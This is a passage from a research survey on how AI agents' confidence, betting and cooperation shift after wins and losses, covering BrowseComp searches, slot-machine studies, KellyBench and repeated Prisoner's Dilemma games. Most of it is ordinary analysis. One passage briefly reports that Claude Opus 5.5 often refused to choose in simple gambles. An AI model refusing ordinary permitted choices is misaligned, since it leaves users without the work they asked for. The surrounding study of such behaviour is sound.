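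The researchers attribute the weak early signal to path switching, or dropping one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 87% of runs included at least one explicit switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. In one example, an agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four searches, although the fourth, which combined terms from the earlier ones, led it to the right person. Its confidence rose to 85% when it opened a page about him. The first two ratings, 70% and 65%, were for a line of search the agent then dropped.

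Harder questions could cause both frequent switching and poor predictions, so Li and colleagues divided the questions by difficulty for one model, GLM-4.7. On the hardest questions, AUROC rose from 0.49 just before the last switch to 0.74 five steps after it, with similar gains on easier questions. This supports their explanation, but predictions could also improve because the agent is nearer to its answer after its last switch and has probably found more evidence.

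The result is harder to interpret because, in their main prompt, the researchers asked models how likely their next action was to produce relevant information, not how likely they were to answer correctly. They also told models to give a lower score if similar earlier searches had failed. Such estimates are unlikely to predict the final outcome well. But two other prompts, which asked about reaching the correct answer, gave the same pattern of weak early predictions and a late rise, though the researchers tried these on only one model and two sets of questions.

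GLM-4.7's failures during BrowseComp runs helped predict the outcome, but its stated confidence hardly reflected them until late in a run. Li and colleagues had another model, GLM-5.1, read the unfinished runs and rate the risk of failure from signs such as repeated unsuccessful searches. Halfway through, these ratings predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. GLM-4.7's confidence was the better predictor only at the end, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the ratings.

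Early confidence was more informative in TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Three models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point. Commands change files, so an early mistake can limit what the agent does later, whereas a bad search usually only wastes time. Agents also switched approach less often on these tasks.

An agent's confidence can have a good AUROC just because the agent recognises hard tasks, even if it has not noticed how its current attempt is going. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates these two abilities by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to state a confidence that matched the eventual outcome of its attempt. On recorded attempts at household tasks, text adventures and online shopping, its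 AUROC rose from near 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85. But a formula that used only the step number and output length did better than the trained model on two of these three kinds of task.

The model Hathidara trained on live household tasks learned to predict from its first step which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An agent needs to distinguish such attempts to respond correctly to its own successes and failures, since the task's difficulty is the same in both.

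### Does a run of successes inflate confidence?

A direct test would plant a history of successes in one agent's context and a history of failures with the same length and content in another's, then ask both agents to estimate their chance of succeeding at the same new task. No published experiment appears to have done this.

A success is evidence of ability, so higher confidence after a success would not by itself show a bias. With a Beta(8,2) prior, an agent's estimate of its success rate starts at 80%. It should rise to 11/13, or 85%, after three successes and fall to 8/13, or 62%, after three failures. Confidence is inflated only if the gap between the estimates after success and after failure is larger than the evidence supports, or if successes raise the estimate too much.

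Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment is close to the design needed to test whether early successes change confidence. Of the 512 sequences, 64 begin with three solvable tasks and 64 with three unsolvable ones, so confidence on the fourth contract could be compared between the two groups. The published results average over all orders at each position, which hides any such difference. A new analysis would also have to account for declined contracts, because a model that declined never learned whether it would have succeeded.

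*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports the closest test to date, run on 11 models in October 2026. Each of 256 invented jobs came with a log of 180 to 365 past runs for each of two tools. The better tool had worked 80 to 93% of the time and the worse one 50 to 70%. A scripted run with one of the tools then succeeded or failed by chance, and the model wrote a lesson from it. A fresh copy of the model saw the log, the latest result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

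One more result should hardly matter after hundreds of runs. If a tool has worked 261 times out of 300, another failure lowers its success rate from 87.0% to 86.7%. Yet when the better tool failed by chance and the models read a lesson about that failure, they chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. They did so 0.4% of the time when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, so nearly all of the effect came from the written lesson rather than the failure itself.

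A lucky success of the worse tool had no comparable effect. Nakayashiki estimated that reading the lesson instead of the irrelevant note increased the effect of the better tool's chance failure on the models' choices by 11.2 percentage points, but increased the effect of the worse tool's lucky success by only 0.2 points. Much of the effect of failure came from jobs where the log did not include a statement that failures were independent, so a recent failure might have meant the tool was broken. Six of the 11 models showed a clear effect, while Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and three others showed little or none.

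This is limited evidence against the idea that luck readily makes current models overconfident. The models saw one success next to a long log that contradicted it, and they chose a tool without stating how confident they were. A run of successes on an unfamiliar job, with no log to consult, might influence them more.

Other studies also find that models react more strongly to bad news than to good news, though none put a series of real outcomes in the context. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a model was told that its answer was right or wrong, regardless of the truth. When told it was wrong, it abandoned 22 to 32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its incorrect ones. Being told it was right changed its accuracy by less than one point. However, a model that is told it is right has no reason to change its answer,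 so this test could not have detected inflated confidence.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) used a memory test to measure confidence. Corrective feedback lowered it, and whether the model had been right about an item did not significantly predict its confidence in that item. Praise and criticism can also have an effect when they are not tied to any outcome. In *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations* (2025), models' ratings of their own ability were fairly stable under encouragement and varied widely under criticism.

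These findings fit poorly with the result of the casino games described earlier, in which an early Claude model learned much more from wins than from losses. The newer studies measured different things in different models, so they don't overturn that result.

### When stated confidence and action disagree

After several failures, an agent may lower its stated chance of success but keep accepting the same contracts. If each contract either gains or loses $1, this is sensible when the estimate falls from 80% to 60%, because the contracts are still worth accepting. If it falls to 40%, the agent should expect to lose an average of 20 cents per contract, so continuing to accept them is inconsistent with its stated confidence.

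Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, observed this kind of mismatch, though without any history of failures. Their models could answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer cost λ points, and abstaining earned nothing. Answering with confidence c has an expected score of c − (1 − c)λ, so a model should answer only if

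c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

A model should answer only when its confidence is high enough to justify risking the penalty for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 10 points, that means a confidence of at least 91%. GPT-5-nano's average confidence on a very hard exam was 51%, yet at penalties of 10 or more its decisions agreed with this rule only 19% of the time. Most of the other models also kept answering when they should have abstained. Telling them to use their confidence made almost no difference.

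Barkan and colleagues' models, by contrast, nearly always accepted contracts above some level of confidence and declined those below it. The payments in that experiment never changed, so a fixed threshold was enough, whereas Wang and colleagues' models had to work out a new threshold for each penalty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this explanation, because its models adjusted how often they abstained when the prompt stated the threshold. The researchers also altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B. Strengthening a pattern associated with high confidence made the model abstain less, and weakening the pattern made it abstain more, so confidence can affect decisions.

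An agent might instead keep stating 80% after its failures but start declining contracts, even though by its own estimate each one would earn it 60 cents on average. It may have become more averse to losses, or the number it states may not be the estimate it acts on. Betting games test the first explanation more directly. Sonnet 3.5 came fairly close to this pattern, with its acceptance rate falling far more than its confidence. But its confidence did fall somewhat, and a high threshold for accepting contracts can explain why its acceptance rate fell so much more.

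It is also unclear what a model's stated confidence measures. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question, rated their confidence, and were told only afterwards that they could withdraw the answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, ratings chosen from a ten-point verbal scale predicted whether a model would keep its answer better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC between 0.05 and 0.26 higher. If agents' ratings work the same way, a drop after failure may show only that the agent is less willing to commit, not that it estimates its chances more accurately.

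## Risk-taking after wins and losses in betting games

An agent may take bigger risks after a failure even if its stated chance of success hasn't changed. Betting games measure this directly, because each bet puts a known amount at risk. On one simulated slot machine, several small language models often kept betting until they had lost all their money. It is less clear whether losing made them raise their bets.

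### Four reactions to past results

Psychologists who study gambling have names for several reactions to past results:

- Loss chasing means raising the share of one's funds at risk after a loss. A player who has just lost $10 of $100 bets $20 on the next round.
- The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a streak makes the opposite result more likely. After five heads in a row, a player bets on tails because tails is "due".
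- The hot-hand belief is the expectation that a streak will continue. A player who has won three times bets more because they are "on a roll".
- The house-money effect is a tendency to take bigger risks with winnings than with one's original money. A player who is $50 ahead bets the whole $50 because it feels like the casino's.

The gambler's fallacy and the hot-hand belief lead to opposite predictions, but they can have the same source. *CogBias* (2026), a study of biases in language models, cites work by Rabin (2002) that traces both to the belief that small samples should resemble the long run. Someone with this belief expects a few coin flips to be about half heads, so they expect tails after a run of heads. If the run continues, they may decide that the coin favors heads and start betting on heads.

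A bet alone doesn't show why the player made it. A player who bets more after three losses may think a win is due or may want to win the money back.

### Why known odds make a cleaner test

If a player knows the odds and the rounds are independent, past results don't help predict the next one. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) points out that eight flips of a fair coin have the same 1 in 256 chance of producing HTTTTTTT as TTHTHHTH, though most people think the second sequence looks more random. A player who expects a streak to change the chance of winning the next round is therefore mistaken.

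A loss still changes how much money the player has, so the size of the next bet can reasonably change. The Kelly criterion, a rule for making money grow as fast as possible in the long run, gives the share of one's funds to bet:

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

Here p is the chance of winning and r is the profit on each dollar bet if the bet wins. With p = 0.4 and r = 2, the share to bet is (0.8 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.10, so a player with $100 should bet $10 and, after losing it, $9. The share doesn't depend on past results, but the bet in dollars falls after a loss because the player has less money. With p = 0.3 and the same r, the formula gives −0.05, which means the player shouldn't bet.

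When the player doesn't know the odds, past results are evidence about them, and it is harder to say what counts as an overreaction. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven open models 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The smaller models often changed their predictions too little, while the larger ones often became too certain. If one of the larger models bet more after a run of wins, it might be drawing too strong a conclusion from real evidence, which is different from finding a pattern in results known to be random.

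### Six models at a slot machine

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six small or older models play a simulated slot machine, starting each game with $100. The prompt listed the results of earlier rounds, and the model chose whether to bet again or stop. The machine paid three times the bet 30% of the time and nothing otherwise. It returned an average of 90 cents per dollar bet, so the best decision was to stop at once.

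In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose an amount from $5 to $100. The researchers also made 32 prompts by including or leaving out each of five additions: an instruction to set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a suggestion that there might be a hidden pattern, the payout, and the win rate. Each model played 50 games with each prompt under each betting rule.

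| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Average rounds, fixed bets | Average rounds, chosen bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |

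Every model went bankrupt more often when it chose its own bets. Some of this follows from the rules, since a player who chooses the bet can lose all $100 in one round, while a player who bets $10 at a time can't lose it in fewer than ten. In 320 of Gemini's 769 bankruptcies with chosen bets, the model lost all its money on its first bet, before it had any results to react to.

### Measuring loss chasing

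To measure the reaction to losses, Lee and colleagues divided each bet by the balance at the time. If rₜ is this ratio in round t, their loss-chasing index is the average, over all losses followed by another bet, of

max(0, (rₜ₊₁ − rₜ) / rₜ)

Suppose a model bets $10 from $100 and loses, then bets $20 from the remaining $90. The ratio of bet to balance rises 122%, from 0.10 to 0.222. If the model bets $10 again instead, the ratio still rises 11%, to 0.111, because the balance is smaller. The index should therefore be compared with its value in games where the bet is fixed. After a single loss, the ratio rose by an average of 58% with chosen bets and 10% with fixed bets.

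The comparison removes only part of the problem, because repeating the same bet after a loss raises the ratio more when the bet is larger. A model that loses $25 from $100 and bets $25 again raises its ratio by 33%. All six models chose bets that averaged more than $10, and Gemini's averaged $44.80, so some of the gap between 58% and 10% probably comes from larger bets rather than from a reaction to losing.

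The index also counts any fall in the ratio as zero, so a model that bets erratically gets a positive score. A model that bets either 10% or 20% of its balance at random each round doubles its ratio a quarter of the time, which gives an average rise of 25% even though the model isn't reacting to losses. The 58% figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on loss chasing than as an estimate.

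When agents could choose their bets, the ratio of bet to balance rose by 28% on average after a single win. When bets were fixed, the ratio could only fall after a win, because the balance grew, and the index counts a fall as zero. Betting more after a win fits both the hot-hand belief and the house-money effect, but random changes in the bet could again explain some of the rise.

On this machine, a winning $5 bet makes a profit of $10, so a player who starts with $100 and loses a $10 bet needs to bet only $5 to return to $100 with a win. Trying to win back the money therefore doesn't explain a larger bet after one loss.

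The models' written reasoning gives some evidence of loss chasing. When the models chose their bets, five of the six used words about recovering losses more often after losses. But the word count doesn't distinguish plans to recover losses from warnings against trying. In one of the researchers' examples of such reasoning, GPT-4.1-mini wrote about the temptation to bet more after three losses, then added that "increasing bets rapidly can lead to depleting funds if losses continue".

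Planted histories could test the reaction to losses more directly. In one history, the agent might start at $100 and lose a $10 bet, while in another it starts at $70 and gains $20 by winning a $10 bet. Both end at $90, so if the prompt stated the odds, a difference in the next bet would have to come from the histories and not from the balance.

### The freedom to change the bet

Choosing one's own bets involves several freedoms, and Lee and colleagues separated them by adding one at a time in games played by LLaMA-3.1-8B.

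| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds | Average bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program bets $70 every round | 2% | 18% | 1.0 | $67.80 |
| The model picks one bet of up to $70 and keeps it | 5% | 45% | 1.9 | $36.60 |
| The model picks a new bet of up to $70 each round | 85% | 100% | 15.9 | $30.90 |
| The model picks a new bet of up to $100 each round | 80% | 100% | 15.1 | $31.10 |

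The bankruptcy rate rose from 5% to 85% when the model could change its bet between rounds. Larger bets can't explain the increase, because the betting limit was the same in both conditions and the average bet was slightly lower when the model could change it. Lee and colleagues conclude that letting the model choose its bets leads to bankruptcy because it can choose again after a loss.

But LLaMA could have gone bankrupt this often without raising its bets after losses. A player who always bets a third of the original $100 and never stops voluntarily has a 69% chance of going bankrupt within 15 rounds. LLaMA's main mistake was to keep playing a losing game. Being free to change the bet seems to have kept it playing, perhaps because it could always bet less instead of stopping. The results are clear evidence that LLaMA kept playing after losses, which sunk costs could also explain, but much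 weaker evidence that it raised its bets.

Comparisons with equal maximum bets support this reading. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini played with limits of $10, $30, $50 and $70, either betting the limit every round or choosing any amount up to it. Averaged over the three models, choosing the amount raised the bankruptcy rate by 7 to 45 percentage points. With the $70 limit, Gemini went bankrupt in 62% of games when it chose its bets and 20% when it didn't. It bet less per round when it chose ($47.90 against $64.50) but played about twice as many rounds.

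### Prompts that encourage or discourage betting

These comparisons used a prompt with all five additions. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini never went bankrupt with the basic prompt under any of the four limits, but with the full prompt, a $70 limit and a free choice of bets, they went bankrupt in 40% and 56% of games, respectively. Any tendency to gamble therefore depended heavily on the instructions. The prompt could also include lines such as "Currently 4 consecutive losses", which may have encouraged the models to react to streaks.

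Stating the odds didn't stop the models from betting. Lee and colleagues compared prompts with the same number of additions in four of the models. With four additions, the models went bankrupt in 42.0% of games when the prompt stated both the payout and the win rate, and in 46.8% when it left out one of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku once wrote that three losses in a row suggested "a potential cold streak", even though its prompt stated the 30% win rate.

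Telling the models what the odds implied worked better. In games with a $70 limit, the researchers added an explanation that the game loses money on average and that stopping immediately gives the best expected result. When the models could choose their bets, this cut bankruptcy from 32% to 2% for Gemini, from 15% to 0% for Gemma and from 82% to 47% for LLaMA. Without the explanation, Gemini and Gemma had apparently failed to work out the right decision or to act on it. LLaMA often did not follow it even when the prompt stated it.

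Imitation explains little of this behaviour. The researchers put a sample game in the prompt in which the player bet either cautiously or more and more boldly. In games where it chose its own bets, LLaMA went bankrupt about 82% of the time after either example. Of the three commercial models tested, only Gemini reacted clearly. It went bankrupt in 21% of games after the cautious example and 52% after the bold one. A bookkeeping error in the examples made bold betting look somewhat more profitable than it was, which may have contributed to this difference.

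### What happens when models set their own targets

Lee and colleagues studied targets in an investment game. In each round, the model could leave with its money or choose one of three gambles, which had a 50% chance of paying 1.8 times the stake, a 25% chance of paying 3.6 times, or a 10% chance of paying 9 times. All three lost 10% of the stake on average, so a preference for one over another shows an attitude to risk rather than a search for better returns.

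When the prompt told models to set their own target, they went bankrupt in about 36% of games, compared with 19% otherwise. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini's bankruptcy rate rose from 16.1% to 49.5%, while Gemma's rose only from 10.6% to 10.9%. An instruction to maximise reward had almost no effect on the average bankruptcy rate.

The models also chose the riskiest gamble more often, in 38 to 42% of decisions instead of 26 to 32%. Taking more risk can be sensible when a player has a target. For example, a player with $50 who wants $180 has a 25% chance of reaching it with a single win on the middle gamble. Two straight wins on the safest gamble are equally likely but bring the player to at most $162. A model that takes more risk to reach a target may therefore be pursuing it competently, even though it would do better not to play.

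The models often raised their targets, which should at least have given them a point at which to stop. They raised an explicitly stated target in 25 to 37% of the games in which they were instructed to set one. Some of these increases followed success. When the researchers counted only targets raised after the model had reached the old one, all four commercial models still raised them more often with the instruction than without it. In one game, for example, GPT-4o-mini had $200 and set a new target of at least $500. An agent that keeps raising its target after reaching it exposes its gains to further losses, even though no failure prompted it to do so.

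### Looking inside the models

Lee and colleagues also examined the activations of LLaMA and Gemma (the numbers each model computes as it processes text) just before each bet. After removing the effects of the balance and the round number, they could use the activations to predict 17% of the variation in the share of its balance that Gemma bet on the slot machine, and 11% for LLaMA. For how much the models raised their bets after a loss, they could predict 6% of the variation for Gemma and 11% for LLaMA. The activations therefore contain some information about the coming bet, but far too little to predict it reliably.

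To test whether they could change the bets, the researchers calculated the difference in activations between unusually bold and unusually cautious rounds. Adding this difference while a model was choosing made it bet a larger share of its balance. Removing the same component cut the average bet from 6.6% to 2.8% of the balance in Gemma and from 21.1% to 15.9% in LLaMA. Adding the pattern they had used to predict bets had no clear effect, so a pattern that predicts risk-taking doesn't necessarily control it.

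In Gemma, adding the difference raised bets somewhat more after losses than after wins. The researchers built the difference from bold and cautious bets, so its effect on bet size is unsurprising. The experiment doesn't trace how a loss leads to a bolder bet, or show that the models feel anything like a craving. Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe behaviour.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, also found a signal in a model's activations that didn't reliably control its bets. People tend to take more risk while a loss is still open, such as a fall in the value of shares they hold, and less once the loss is settled. When the researchers described such situations to several models and asked for a bet, larger settled losses led to larger bets, the opposite of the human pattern. Gemma 3 4B's activations distinguished open losses from settled ones,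 but strengthening or reversing that signal didn't reliably change the model's bets.

### A player whose risk score hardly moved

*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) suggests rigidity rather than loss chasing in GPT-4.1. The model played slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person, starting with $10,000, $500 or $50 respectively. Each session lasted up to 50 rounds. In every round, the model either chose a bet or stopped, and also rated the risk from 0 to 100. The prompt didn't reveal the odds.

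The poor character played for 37.4 rounds on average, the middle-income one for 7.8 and the rich one for 1.1. Much of this difference comes from instructions in the prompt for the poor character to take calculated risks and the rich one to avoid unnecessary risk. As the poor character, GPT-4.1 gave almost the same risk ratings in late rounds as in early ones, with a correlation of 0.032 between rating and round number. For the middle-income character the correlation was 0.320, mostly because the ratings rose over the first five rounds.

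Dubedy takes the flat ratings as evidence that the model hardly learned from results. But a correlation with the round number can't show how the model reacted to individual wins and losses. A model that raised its rating after every loss and lowered it after every win could show no trend across rounds on a machine that pays half the time. The ratings are also self-reports, like the stated confidence in earlier experiments, and they didn't match the bets well. When the poor character rated the risk higher, it tended to bet less.

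The bets give only weak evidence of a hot-hand belief. The middle-income character bet about $30 after two or more wins and $25 after losses. If it started with $500 and made $25 bets, it would have $550 after two wins and $450 after two losses. The $30 and $25 bets would then be 5.5% and 5.6% of its balance, so the model may have been betting a constant share. The poor character's bets barely changed after winning or losing streaks.

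On one of Dubedy's machines, each loss made a win more likely, as people wrongly expect in the gambler's fallacy. The chance of winning started at 40% and rose by 5 percentage points after each loss, up to 80%. A win paid double the bet, so betting became profitable after three losses, when the chance of winning reached 55%. GPT-4.1 rated this machine's fairness at 55.5 out of 100, almost the same as the 54.3 it gave a machine with a constant 35% chance of paying out, which suggests that it didn't detect the pattern.

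### How far this applies to current agents

Newer models handle single gambles more consistently. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a guaranteed amount and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, which has an expected value of 10 tokens. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5. The last figure counts as risk-neutral because the guaranteed amounts rose in steps of one token. The researchers suggest that newer models increasingly calculate the expected value. A model that did this and knew the odds would immediately stop playing Lee and colleagues' slot machine.

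Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than the other leading models. Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose. Neither caution nor refusal would make a model likely to gamble away its money. But the models made single choices with no history of wins and losses, so the results don't show whether a losing streak would change a model's behaviour.

Football betting is closer to the work of an agent. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave five models data on past matches and had them build prediction programs and bet through a whole English Premier League season, which took 500 to 1,000 tool calls. All five models lost money on average, from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5, and in 6 of the 25 runs they lost everything.

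In this task, a long series of losses is evidence that the agent's predictions are worse than the bookmaker's, so it should bet less or change its method. Few agents did either. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 cut its bets from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount after a series of losses. In another, GPT-5.4 decided that it couldn't beat the market and bet pennies for the rest of the season. Both agents did the opposite of loss chasing, and the researchers don't list raising bets to recover losses among the common failures. Runs that kept adapting lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for runs that never adapted, though the strongest models were also the most likely to adapt.

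Bankruptcy can also have causes unrelated to risk-taking. In one run, Kimi wrote a correct program for the Kelly criterion but never used it, because its tool calls kept failing. It ended up accidentally betting 98% of its money on one match.

Slot machines also differ from most agents' work because stopping costs nothing and every further bet loses money on average. A coding agent that gives up after two failed repairs delivers nothing, and a third attempt may well succeed. A closer comparison is an agent deciding how much of a limited budget to spend on its next attempt. The slot-machine results are a reason to test whether such an agent spends more after failures than its chance of success justifies, but they come from models now well behind the best.

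## Repeated games and the length of remembered history

In a repeated game, unlike at a slot machine, the opponent reacts to how the agent plays. If the agent punishes its opponent after a bad round, the opponent may retaliate, and both moves enter the history that the agent reads next. In several such games, language models cooperated less when they could see more of that history.

### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

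In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A common version pays these points:

| | They cooperate | They defect |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for them |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for them | 1 each |

In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But if both defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

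A likely next round changes this, because a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. Suppose the other player cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, and that after every round there is a chance δ of another. Cooperating throughout earns 3 / (1 − δ) points on average. Defecting earns 5 points now and 1 point in every later round, or 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Cooperating earns at least as much if

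δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

At δ = 0.99, cooperating earns 300 points on average and defecting earns 104. This argument for cooperating fails if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both should defect there. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Cooperation of this kind also needs memory, since a player who can't see past rounds can't punish or reward the opponent's earlier moves. A grim player, for example, cooperates until the opponent defects once and then always defects. A tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, while a generous tit-for-tat player sometimes cooperates after a defection. A win-stay lose-shift player repeats its last move if that earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0.

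### How much one defection should count

Suppose two players follow the same rule and cooperate until the second player defects by accident in round 3. The table gives the first player's move and then the second's, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Rule | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Joint points, rounds 3–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | C, D | D, C | D, D | D, D | 22 |
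| Tit-for-tat | C, D | D, C | C, D | D, C | 40 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C, D | D, D | C, C | C, C | 43 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, if the first player forgives at once | C, D | C, C | C, C | C, C | 47 |

Without the slip, the players would have earned 48 points. Two grim players never cooperate again after the slip, while two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other.

Forgiving is cheap in this example, but a player who forgives everything is easy to exploit. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, derive how far to forgive when each intended move has a chance ε of coming out as its opposite. If p is the chance that the opponent meant to cooperate, judged before seeing the move, then after a defection that chance becomes

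pε / (pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε))

This is above one half only if p > 1 − ε. Suppose the error rate is 5% and a player starts with the uniform prior used earlier. After 8 cooperative rounds, p is 9/10, and the probability that a defection was an accident is only 32%. After 48 cooperative rounds, p is 49/50 and that probability is 72%. A longer record of cooperation should therefore make a player more forgiving.

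If players always make the move they intend, every defection is deliberate. Cooperating again can still make sense, because the next decision depends on what the opponent will do from now on, and an opponent who defected deliberately may have stopped.

### From GPT-4 to later models

Most later work starts from the experiments in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025), in which GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. One program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. After that defection, GPT-4 never cooperated with it, even when the researchers changed the order of the options, their labels or the units of the payoffs.

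This defection may have been good play, though it looks like a grudge. The prompt gave the number of rounds, so defecting was the textbook answer, and it also earned the most points against a program that always cooperated after its first move. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance exactly what the program would do, it defected in every round. When they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in round 3. GPT-4 could therefore forgive when given a reason, though it didn't supply one itself. It answered with a single token, so it had no room to reason in writing.

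Later models vary widely in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 of them on 38 games. In ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until round 9 but never in round 10, when its opponent could no longer punish defection. Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds.

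Opus 4.6 could also forgive defections. In one of Affonso's examples, the opponent had cooperated for four rounds and then defected for two. GPT-5 Nano defected in reply, but Opus 4.6 cooperated, reasoning that mutual cooperation would benefit both players in the long run. GPT-4 had never cooperated again after a single defection. One example doesn't show how often Opus 4.6 forgives, or whether it would eventually stop cooperating with an opponent that kept defecting.

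*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes an agent that retaliated and then forgave. Each player chose an amount, and choosing more reduced the other player's profit. In round 6, the experimenters made the opponent choose far more than the cooperative amount, and the agent raised its own amount in response. In round 7, they made the opponent choose unusually little, and the agent immediately returned to the cooperative amount. Because the opponent had made a clear concession, it is uncertain whether the agent would also have forgiven an opponent that merely returned to the cooperative amount.

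The evidence is less reliable on how fast models notice a lasting change in an opponent. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) switched the opponent's strategy partway through a game. In their results table, the model adapted in 3.7 rounds and ten human players in 5.4, but they write in the introduction that the model was slower.

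### Seven models with up to 80 rounds of history

Most of these games lasted no more than ten rounds, so the history stayed short. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the prompt showed, from 0 to 80. They tested seven open models, none close to the current frontier, and ran each combination of model, game and history length three times. The models wrote brief reasoning before each move. The prompt included a 99% chance of another round and the goal of maximising their long-run total.

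Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, there were three other games:

- In the Public Goods Game, three players each keep a point or put it in a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim 2 to 5 points. If the claims differ, both get the lower amount, plus a 2-point bonus for the lower claimant and minus a 2-point penalty for the higher one. Cooperating means claiming 5.
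- In the Trust Game, both players get 10 points if they cooperate and 4 if they defect, and one of them can get 20 by defecting alone.

Against a partner who permanently punishes defection, cooperating earns more than defecting in all four games when the chance of another round is above about 63%. The players faced a 99% chance, so they had a strong incentive to cooperate.

The table shows how often they did, in percent, for six of the 28 combinations of model and game.

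| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3.4 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Traveler's Dilemma | 25.9 | 88.9 | 50.2 | 61.9 | 8.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout, Public Goods | 3.8 | 82.6 | 71.3 | 64.5 | 45.8 |
| Mistral-7B, Trust Game | 14.5 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 37.6 | 34.8 |
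| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

With no history, most models mostly defected, as the theory predicts. A couple of visible rounds usually raised cooperation sharply, but more rounds often lowered it again. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time with two visible rounds and 20.6% with 80.

Liu and colleagues report a decline in 18 of the 28 combinations. They counted any combination whose cooperation did not stay at 95% or higher, without testing whether it had fallen, so Mistral's near-flat results in the Trust Game count as a decline. The overall pattern doesn't depend on such cases, because cooperation fell by more than 20 percentage points between 2 and 80 visible rounds in 15 of the 18. The other three were all Mistral's.

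Even a short record could reduce cooperation. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's drop in cooperation came between 3 visible rounds, when it cooperated 84.9% of the time, and 5. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), a simulation in which agents also moved around and chose their neighbours, a single extra round changed the outcome. Agents that remembered two rounds formed some cooperative groups early on and then drifted apart, while those that remembered three quickly scattered into isolated defectors. Long-context degradation is an unlikely explanation for a change that appears within five lines of text.

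### Replacing the record with cooperation

Liu and colleagues tested the role of history length directly by keeping 80 rounds of the Trust Game in the prompt but replacing all except the most recent ones with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated.

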